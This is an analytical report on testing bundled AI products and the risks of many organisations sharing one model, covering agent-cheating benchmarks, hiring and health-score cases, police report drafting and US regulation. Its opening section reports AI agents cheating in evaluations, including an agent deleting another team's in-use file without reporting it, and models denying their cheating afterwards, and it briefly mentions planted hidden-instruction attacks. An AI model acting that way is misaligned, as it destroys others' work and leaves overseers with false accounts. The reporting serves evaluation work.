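The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat. It tests each model in 25 scenarios, and the score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

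| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Knowing the developer is not enough, because Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Two features from the same company could therefore behave very differently depending on which model each one runs. A platform has a financial reason to use a smaller, cheaper model for features it gives away, and Google calls its faster and cheaper models "Flash".

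Small differences in the table may be chance. Faisal reports an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. The scenarios also give the agent an opportunity to cheat, which most office tasks may not, so a customer shouldn't expect its own agents to cheat at these rates. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

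*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from AISI's hacking tests, with 475 runs for each model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. Most of the models did not admit what they had done when asked afterwards. Customers testing an agent therefore have to inspect the files and records it changed, because the agent's own account may leave out the cheating.

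Public tests like these can help a customer that knows which model it is getting and can choose another, but they do not replace a local test. On Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions, in which an attacker plants commands in material the agent reads, the newest Gemini models were among the strongest. The best model for a company whose agents read outside emails may therefore differ from the best one for a company whose agents tidy its storage.

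### What is known about private companies

Companies rarely publish tests of the AI they use. One exception is a global bank whose innovation laboratory compared ten platforms for building AI agents, including products from Google and Microsoft. A panel of technologists and business staff scored each platform for three kinds of banking work, from 1 to 10 on nine qualities such as memory, planning, and how well it explains its decisions (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026, *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*).

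The totals fell into three clear groups. Google and Microsoft were in the top group, with 67.1 and 63.0 points out of 90, behind the leader H2O.ai on 69.2. But the panel scored live demonstrations in which the vendors used their own presentations. Ali and colleagues then checked how closely the nine scores were correlated, and found that eight of them rose and fell almost perfectly with the total. Memory and support for common technical standards have little to do with each other, so products from such different companies should have had more uneven scores. The most likely explanation is a halo effect, meaning that a panel impressed by a demonstration gave high marks for everything.

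For the credit-risk work, the panel scored how well each platform could adapt to the subject. It did not try to judge whether the answers were correct, since the vendors were not risk specialists. The bank had money, experts and strict regulators, and it was comparing products before adopting any of them. It still did little to measure accuracy, so a formal selection doesn't guarantee a real test. Ali and colleagues recommend repeating runs, recording the steps and scoring each quality in a separate session.

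Annual reports give a broader view of private companies, but with little detail. For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify every passage on AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. Of the 1,561 reports from 2025, 45.2% described the company's own use of AI, but only 19.2% mentioned an outside AI vendor. Microsoft appeared in 98 reports, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38. Another 65 indicated that the company relied on an outside provider but didn't name it.

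Most of these companies probably run Microsoft's or Google's office software, so 98 reports must be far below the number of companies with AI from Microsoft. A board may see no reason to tell shareholders about a feature of its email program. The classifier's errors don't change this conclusion. When Jaworski and Sutton checked it against passages that a person had labelled, it found 91% of the vendor mentions, but a third of the passages it marked were not vendor mentions, so the true share of reports may be lower than 19.2%.

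Companies write about AI risk more often than they used to, but seldom in detail. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 12.2% of the 2025 reports mentioned risks from third parties or suppliers of AI. Jaworski and Sutton rated a report's discussion as substantive if it mostly described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Just 4.3% of the 2025 reports met this standard.

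An investor or regulator therefore can't learn from most annual reports whether a company has tested its vendors' AI. This doesn't mean that 96% of companies have no tests. Companies tend to use general language in annual reports, detailed admissions can create legal trouble, and a company may consider its test results confidential.

### AI that reaches city governments without a tender

Public agencies usually have stricter purchasing rules than companies, which should give them more chances to ask how well a product works. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves and depended entirely on outside suppliers.

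Large purchases typically go through a formal tender, but cheap ones don't. Each city lets staff spend up to a certain amount without one, often with a government payment card. A free or cheap AI tool can still mislead a resident or leak private data, but the spending limits are based on the idea that expensive projects are the risky ones. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor. The data company Palantir gave the New Orleans police predictive software as a gift.

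An IT director whom the researchers call Adrian said that his department often couldn't see what other departments were buying below his city's limit. In another city, staff must send anything that involves a vendor, including donations, through a central review. A city's purchasing rules can therefore cover cheap AI. Johnson and colleagues found that three of the cities had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free tools, though in most places it still depends on somebody telling the reviewers.

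Most of the study's examples are tools that a department sought out, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI features added to software a city already runs.

The study also gives reasons to doubt that a full tender leads to testing. IT reviewers usually checked whether software was secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other systems. They did not typically check whether a model's predictions were valid, or whether it would work on data unlike its training data, because reviewers of ordinary software assume that it does what its programmers intended. One team bought an AI chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give residents false information. Cities also had to sign the contract before they could use the system, so they could not test it on their own cases first. Several employees regretted terms they had agreed to before problems appeared. In an extreme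 case, a city's contract allowed only five phone calls for support.

Some cities had begun to ask vendors about a model's training data, test conditions and measured performance, using questions from a fact sheet by the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. The answers describe what the vendor found elsewhere, like the model descriptions that hospitals get. The coalition's template contract goes further by requiring the vendor to give the city a way to monitor and audit the system. Neither helps with a product bought for less than the spending limit, because the city then accepts the vendor's standard terms.

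The sample leans towards large cities, which the researchers reached through personal contacts. They held the interviews when most of the cities were just starting to change their rules. Employees in the smaller cities were more likely to feel behind and be unsure what to ask. This resembles the gap between independent hospitals and members of hospital systems, but seven cities are too few to measure how much small and large cities differ.

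### Draft One and police reports

Axon supplies many US police departments with body cameras and the online system that stores their recordings. In April 2024 it released Draft One, which transcribes the audio from a recording and uses an OpenAI language model to write a first draft of the officer's report. A department can add Draft One to its existing Axon system, either alone or as part of a subscription to Axon's AI features. The department still has to decide to buy it, but does not have to look for a supplier or connect any data.

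Axon says the officer remains the author. The officer must fill in gaps in the draft, review the text and sign off on its accuracy before submitting it. Axon also says it adjusted the language model to keep to the facts in the transcript. It promotes the product mainly as a way to save officers time.

At least one police department has tested the claim that AI saves officers time. In *No Man's Hand* (2024), Ian Adams and colleagues report a randomised trial at the department in Manchester, New Hampshire. Officers with AI assistance did not write their reports significantly faster than officers without it. This is stronger evidence than most customers collect about bundled AI, although it comes from one department and an early version of the product. The trial also does not show how often the drafts are wrong.

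The easiest way to study that would be to compare each draft with the report the officer signed, as some hospitals do with AI-drafted notes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One did not keep the original draft. An Axon product manager had explained in a public discussion that this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create extra disclosure work for police and prosecutors. Defence lawyers could indeed ask for every draft. But a department that used the product as supplied could not count its officers' corrections afterwards, or find out which statements in a disputed report had come from the AI. Since January 2026, a California law has required police to keep the first AI draft.

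A department elsewhere could still test the drafts by saving copies during a pilot, or by having someone check each statement in them against a sample of recordings. Just watching 50 half-hour recordings would take 25 hours. A large force could manage that, but it would be a considerable burden for one with a dozen officers.

Without such a test, people outside the department may be the first to notice a mistake. In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told local police that it would not accept reports drafted with AI. The office cited an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

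## What is the danger when many customers rely on one untested model?

If many customers run the same model and none has tested it, one fault can harm people at all of them, and may go unnoticed for years. If the model fails a person at one organisation, it may also fail them at the next. There is good evidence that AI systems share errors, even when they come from different companies. It is less clear that sharing a model does more harm overall than using many different ones, and most research on that question concerns hiring rather than medicine.

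### From Windows to algorithms

A monoculture exists when many organisations depend on the same software or model. The word comes from farming, where a disease that kills one plant can kill a whole field of identical ones. Geer, Pfleeger and five other security experts (2003) applied it to Microsoft in *CyberInsecurity*, arguing that because nearly everyone ran Windows, one flaw in it put most of the world's computers at risk. A trade group that had long opposed Microsoft in competition cases published the report, but that does not affect whether the argument is sound. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, thought that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest had probably been the first to use the word this way, in 1997.

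Geer lost his job at a consulting company after the report came out, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Three years later Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code differently on each computer, so that an attack written for one machine would often fail on the next. Customers could then run the same product without all having exactly the same weakness.

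The best-known recent example of a monoculture failing is the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike is a security company whose software runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a small file of new detection rules that made Windows crash, mainly because one part of the system expected 21 inputs and another supplied 20 (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March when it released the file, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

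The file had crashed about 8.5 million computers by the time CrowdStrike withdrew it, 78 minutes after release. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* notes that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working. Customers could delay new versions of the software itself but not these rule files, so they could not test this one first. CrowdStrike later gave customers more control over when they receive these files.

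A model's errors can be harder to notice than a computer crash. In the CrowdStrike outage, users knew within minutes that their computers had crashed, and so many crashed at once that the cause was soon obvious. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the affected software was back online ten days later. A sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases keeps producing scores every 15 minutes. Each missed patient looks like an ordinary hard case, and staff at one hospital can't see that the same thing is happening at hundreds of others.

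### The same number of mistakes, concentrated on fewer people

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and 1,000 good applicants apply to all three. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that a good applicant is rejected by all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is about one person in this group. If the employers share one model and use it in the same way, all three reject the same 100 people.

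The employers make 300 wrong rejections in both cases. With separate models, 243 people are wrongly rejected once, 27 twice and one three times. With a shared model, 100 people are each wrongly rejected three times. An employer that carefully tests its model on its own applicants will measure a 10% error rate either way, so no such test can show that other employers are rejecting the same people.

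Sharing a model therefore makes outcomes more extreme, though it doesn't by itself increase the average number of errors. Everyone benefits if the model is good and suffers if it is bad. This matters most when people depend on having an alternative. For example, a patient who seeks a second opinion gains little if the second hospital's software makes the same mistake.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions

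Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall, even when it is more accurate than each user's own method and no unexpected failure occurs. In their basic model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate according to either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both.

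This invented example uses one of their ranking models. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to any firm. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 59% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.230 |
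| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then ends up with 1.233 points, less than the 1.241 it would have had if both had kept their own evaluators.

When both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire has to take the algorithm's second choice, while an independent evaluator might have noticed a good candidate whom the algorithm had underrated. Adopting the algorithm also makes a firm better at taking the best candidate away from its rival, and the firm has no reason to consider the rival's loss.

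The loss in this case is under 1%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%, and one with three firms and a loss of about 0.2%. Under some ranking models there is no loss at all, and if the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, everyone gains from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan also point out that a small, steady loss is hard to notice.

The theorem doesn't fit hospitals well, because it relies on firms competing for the same candidates. A hospital that correctly identifies a septic patient doesn't take that patient away from another hospital. The theorem fits better when a recruitment or lending platform supplies the same scoring model to competing firms.

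### Do AI systems share their errors?

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring shared failure by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. In the example of the three employers, the shared model scores 100 (10% divided by 0.1%), and the separate models score 1.

In their experiments with credit and census data, models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different examples from the same source, although both sets were about equally accurate. Results were mixed for foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Image classifiers built on one foundation model shared fewer failures than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Retraining the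 whole foundation model for each task also led to fewer shared failures than training only a final layer. This suggests that local fine-tuning might make customers' errors less alike, but the experiments compared different tasks, while customers of a bundled model use it for the same task at different sites.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Connor Toups and colleagues used the *HAPI* records of commercial AI services to count how often all three companies' services for a task got the same case wrong. The third column of the table shows the product of the three error rates, which is how often this would happen if the errors were independent.

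| Task | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions in faces | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Recognising spoken digits | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Judging whether food-delivery reviews are positive | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

When one service improved, it rarely helped the people whom every service had failed. Cases that every service got wrong made up 27% of the errors a service could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. In one year, Amazon's service corrected 303 mistakes on the food-delivery reviews, and at least one competitor had already gotten each one right.

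Human experts share errors too. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists judging skin images were even more likely than AI models to be right or wrong on the same ones. But the models' results overlapped more on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the dermatologists' results did not.

Large language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even when their developers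 and designs differed. A customer that buys a competitor's model instead of using its platform's may therefore get many of the same mistakes.

This also weakens tests in which one AI model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right when it would have given the same answers. This problem probably affects Stanford's automatic check of ChatEHR less, since the check compares each claim with passages from the patient's record.

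Some of this agreement may only reflect hard questions. If a recording is too noisy for anyone to understand, three unrelated services will all get it wrong. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the language-model data, allowing for each question's difficulty. The excess agreement shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

That result doesn't show that the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions they get wrong because of it will look hard. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 40 models of one type to predict people's incomes. The shared errors seemed to vanish when the researchers analysed these models alone, but reappeared when they added other types of model for comparison.

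Other work from 2026 mostly still finds more shared failure than expected. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 between the weaknesses of leading models on 62 tasks, and 0.84 after adjusting for difficulty. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) found that all 67 models it tested missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model that already allowed for correlated errors predicted a little over 2%. That is a small number of problems, and the pattern held in open-ended maths but not in other subjects.

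*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This is weaker evidence of similarity between the models than it looks, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they have nothing in common.

Similar output can also come from different reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI assistants had made programmers' code more alike in style, but the programmers' approaches to the problem remained varied.

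### What happened to job applicants

The best evidence from AI in use comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that scores job applicants on how they play online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the vendor's models rated 42% of applications as not recommended, and employers usually rejected those applicants without anyone reading the application.

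Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If the decisions had been independent, with the same average rejection rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. With independent decisions, ten would have been enough.

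Pymetrics usually built separate models for its clients, so most of these applicants were not scored by the same model twice. But the company reused a person's game results for 330 days, so different models scored the same performance. Customers can therefore have a partial monoculture even if each has its own version of a vendor's model.

The researchers contrast their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies and found that rejections looked independent. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the algorithms, because the earlier researchers made their invented applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and even unconnected employers tend to reject the same weak ones. The pymetrics study also didn't measure whether the games predict job performance, so it doesn't show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

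The same records give employers a strong reason to test models locally. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a warning level, and the vendor's researchers had earlier found nothing of concern in pooled data. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about 11% of positions fell below 0.8 for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. An employer could have found this by testing its own positions, but would have missed it by relying on the vendor's pooled figure.

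### A health score that measured the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest example of one flaw reaching many patients. It examined a commercial score that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from specialised nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million Americans a year.

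The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients who scored just high enough for the hospital in the study to automatically offer them extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

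An ordinary accuracy test would not have found the problem, because the score predicted costs well for both groups. If a hundred hospitals had tested the score against the vendor's chosen outcome, all of them would have approved it. The researchers found the flaw because they had the medical records and compared the scores with how ill the patients were.

Using several vendors would not necessarily have helped either. Tools of this kind typically predicted cost, so a hospital that switched to a competitor's score might well have ended up with the same bias.

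### The chance that nobody reports a fault

A widely used model has many customers who could discover its faults. If each of n customers independently has a chance p of finding and publishing a fault, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. Epic's first sepsis model had 170 customers by mid-2021.

| Chance that each customer finds and publishes the fault | Chance that none of 170 does |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3% |
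| 1% | 18% |
| 0.4% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 84% |

A small change in how carefully each customer tests therefore makes a large difference. At 1%, at least one of the 170 customers will probably report the fault, but at 0.1% it will probably stay hidden.

The history of the sepsis model suggests that a customer's real chance of publishing an independent test was low. If the model had averaged 85 customers over its first four years, and each had a 1% chance per year of publishing such a test, the chance of four years without one would have been only about 3%. The first test without an Epic author took about four years to appear, so each customer's yearly chance was probably well below 1%. This is one case, though, and the Colorado team with an Epic co-author had already reported late alerts in 2019.

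The calculation wrongly assumes that customers act independently. They have the same documents from the vendor and often test against the same outcome, so a fault that one customer's test misses will often escape the others too. Suppose that the usual tests can detect only half of all faults, with each customer having a 2% chance of finding any one of them, and that the other half, like the bias in the health score, are invisible to those tests. The average chance is still 1%, but the probability that nobody finds a given fault rises from 18% to about 52%.

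Each customer may also leave the testing to the others. Academic medical centres publish most of the tests, and they may all overlook a fault that appears only in small rural hospitals. But a published finding can also encourage other customers to check the model themselves, as happened after the Michigan study.

### The advantages of sharing a model

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Among other points, they say that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and correct, because the outcomes follow directly from one ranking rather than from the interaction of many algorithms.

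The health score supports this. Its manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on an alternative that reduced the bias by 84% by predicting both illness and cost. If 100 hospitals had each built their own flawed score, somebody would have had to find and repair 100 flaws. A shared model is easier to correct, but somebody still has to find the fault first, and customers have to receive the correction. CrowdStrike stopped sending its faulty file within 78 minutes, but about half of Epic's sepsis customers were still using the old model nearly three years after the new one came out.

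Hedden and Raghavan also object to the claim that monoculture shuts more people out of work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job however many algorithms the employers use, although the algorithms can change which ten. In the three-employer example, a shared model shuts out 100 good applicants instead of one only because each employer accepts everyone above a fixed standard rather than filling a fixed number of jobs.

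Some applicants may even benefit. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which all employers share one ranking, so a candidate who gets one offer gets offers from everyone and can pick a favourite. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated job market with real CVs. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same language model. Applying widely also helped less. People who applied to 30 employers were about twice as likely to get a job as those who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random. But employers did worst with a single shared model, because they hired fewer of the best applicants.

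Firms can also limit the damage by looking for information that their competitors lack. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated how much worse a hiring market can do when each firm acts in its own interest, and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a serious risk to overall welfare in markets like the one it studied.

These arguments about jobs don't carry over well to hospitals. The number of septic patients who go undetected isn't fixed, so a better model can help all septic patients and a bad one can miss many more. The extra-care programme was closer to hiring because places were limited, and its harm came from giving places to the wrong people. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work.

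They take more seriously the objection that monoculture can prevent people from discovering something better. If everyone acts on the same misleading early evidence, nobody tries the alternative. They proved that, given enough time, groups that learn independently are more likely to identify the better of two options. By the same reasoning, if nearly all hospitals used their records vendor's sepsis model, there would be little evidence on whether a competitor's model works better. A few hospitals trying something else may be enough to avoid this.

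A vendor could also combine several models into one shared system. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, a combined system chose better candidates than a single ordinary algorithm or many separate ones. However, combining models can't correct an error that all of them make, as with the maths problems that all 67 language models failed.

Finally, customers with the same model don't necessarily have the same failures. The accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model varied widely among hospitals in a single network, and customers that localise the second version each have a different model. These differences make one fault less likely to harm patients everywhere at once, much as Microsoft's scrambled code made it harder for one attack to reach every computer. But a fault at only one hospital will probably stay hidden unless that hospital tests the model itself.

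## Who is required to test bundled AI today?

US government agencies have the clearest duty to test AI. No rule in force in December 2026 clearly requires a private US hospital to measure the accuracy of a bundled model on its own patients. Federal rules require the hospital to look for discrimination and, until 28 December, require the vendor to describe the model. US bank supervisors expect large banks to validate the models they buy, but their guidance is not enforceable. The European Union has adopted duties for organisations that use high-risk AI but has postponed them until at least December 2027.

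### What EHR vendors have to disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies EHR software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, and nearly all hospitals use it.

In 2024 ONC issued the HTI-1 rule, which made providing information about AI a condition of certification. Since January 2025, vendors have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include the tool's developer, funder, intended patients, training data, validation process and performance. ONC calls the result a model card. Vendors also have to manage the risks of these tools.

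HTI-1 doesn't require anyone to test a model at the hospital that uses it. A vendor with no external validation to report can comply by marking that information as unavailable, and the hospital doesn't have to read the model card.

ONC's next rule, HTI-5, removes both the model cards and the risk management duty. ONC published it on 28 October 2026 and it takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the congressional watchdog. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). ONC still removed the model cards and the risk management duty, although a large majority of public comments opposed this.

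The California Department of Justice (2026) set out ONC's reasons in a letter opposing the change. ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or training to use model cards, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It also said that the expected benefits had not appeared, that companies outside the certification programme did not face the same rules, and that the burden held back innovation.

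California replied that hospitals do want the information. In an inquiry that began in August 2022, many hospitals told the state that they relied on vendors' own assessments that their tools were unbiased, and that they generally knew little about how vendors built them. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important.

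Neither finding shows that hospitals used the cards. The inquiry began more than two years before vendors had to supply them, and the survey's respondents belonged to a coalition that promotes responsible AI. But ONC's evidence is weak too, because hospitals rarely publish what their staff read. Nonalgorithmic points out that the cards were meant mainly for hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams to consult before a tool went live.

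ONC's complaint about uneven rules has more support. HTI-1 covers only AI that vendors supply as part of certified software, and most hospitals that use AI also have some from other companies. That gap could equally be a reason to extend the rule to those companies.

After 28 December a hospital can still demand the same information in a contract, and Nonalgorithmic recommends doing so for every purchase and every model update. This is harder with bundled AI because a feature added in an update comes without a new contract. The hospital may have to wait until its EHR agreement is up for renewal, and even then a small hospital has little leverage.

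### What hospitals have to do about discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including those at nearly every US hospital. A 2024 regulation applies this prohibition to tools that support clinical decisions. The regulation covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

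Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of these tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. For each one they find, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. When HHS issued the regulation, it said that what counts as reasonable would depend partly on the hospital's size and resources and on what the vendor had told it.

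A hospital could probably comply by listing its tools' inputs, asking its vendors questions and setting rules for the riskier tools. Comparing a model's error rates between groups would be good evidence of reasonable effort, but the regulation doesn't require it. The regulation also doesn't require the hospital to check overall accuracy, so a sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases in every group might raise no concern.

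Searching a tool's inputs can also miss serious bias. The developer of the health score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had deliberately left race out, and the bias came from using cost as a measure of illness. A hospital would have had to list the score because it used age and sex, but the inputs would not have revealed the racial bias. The general ban on discrimination would still have applied. The scheduling tool that clinicians examined at the University of California, San Francisco, did use ethnicity, but the regulation probably doesn't cover it because the tool booked appointments and did not guide treatment.

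A federal court has struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that concern gender identity, but not the section on decision tools. HHS (2026) announced in June that the core protections remain in effect. Enforcement is less certain. Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology noted that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and reorganised, which made the department's intentions less clear.

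HTI-5 makes this duty harder to meet. The model cards showed hospitals whether a tool used traits such as race or age. From 28 December, the certification programme will no longer require vendors to disclose this, though hospitals will still have to make reasonable efforts to find out.

### When the FDA steps in

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision support software, mainly tools that give clinicians recommendations whose basis they can check for themselves. Tools that analyse medical images aren't exempt.

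The FDA's 2022 guidance listed an alert for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as an example of a device. Such guidance doesn't bind vendors, and hospitals kept using Epic's sepsis model. The FDA's January 2026 revision drops most of the wording that automatically classified software for urgent decisions as a device, but at least one passage still classifies it that way, according to the National Law Review. It is therefore less clear than before whether a bundled sepsis alert counts as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA kept many of its existing policies and did not fundamentally deregulate these tools.

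If a model counts as a device, the vendor must satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. A hospital that buys it has no general duty to repeat the vendor's tests on its own patients. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. But when a model fails to flag a septic patient, staff may never suspect the software, so these reports are unlikely to reveal that the model's sensitivity is low.

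### Voluntary guidance and state laws

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and CHAI published guidance on using AI responsibly. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they validated a tool, check it for bias and monitor it after launch, with more effort for riskier tools. The two organisations issued it as voluntary guidance, not an accreditation standard, and planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. According to California's letter, 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, use CHAI's model card. These cards could replace some of what HTI-5 removes if vendors agree to fill them in.

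An accreditor can put pressure on hospitals without a new law, because losing accreditation can threaten a hospital's Medicare payments. If the Joint Commission turned its advice on monitoring into a standard, most US hospitals would have a strong reason to follow it.

State laws mostly regulate what happens to patients. California's attorney general has warned that hospitals may break state law if they double-book patients because AI predicts they will miss appointments, or if they use AI to draft notes that contain misleading information. A hospital that tests these tools is less likely to break the law, but these examples do not specify a test it must run. Since January 2025, however, California's SB 1120 has required health insurers to periodically review the performance and outcomes of AI they use to decide whether care is medically necessary.

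States can also act against vendors over their claims. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with a health care AI company over allegedly false claims about its product. Such cases give vendors a reason to report accuracy honestly.

### The duty on federal agencies

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo, M-25-21, that gave federal agencies one year to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which includes many medical uses. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its likely effects, and monitor it afterwards. The most relevant agency is the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the largest hospital network in the country.

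The memo also covers cases where an agency has no access to the vendor's code or data. The agency can send the AI system test cases and examine its answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The first option resembles what researchers did with the cloud face-analysis services.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive the memo's safeguards. The memo also takes its definition of an AI system from a 2022 law that excludes AI embedded in common commercial products, such as a word processor. A sepsis model inside an EHR would probably be covered, but an AI feature in an ordinary office suite might not be, even though many officials are most likely to get bundled AI that way.

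### How banks check models they can't see inside

Banks use models, many of them bought from vendors, to decide who gets a loan, detect fraud and estimate losses. In April 2011 two US supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on managing the risk that such models are wrong. The guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, said that banks should validate their own use of vendor products, even if they could not see the code.

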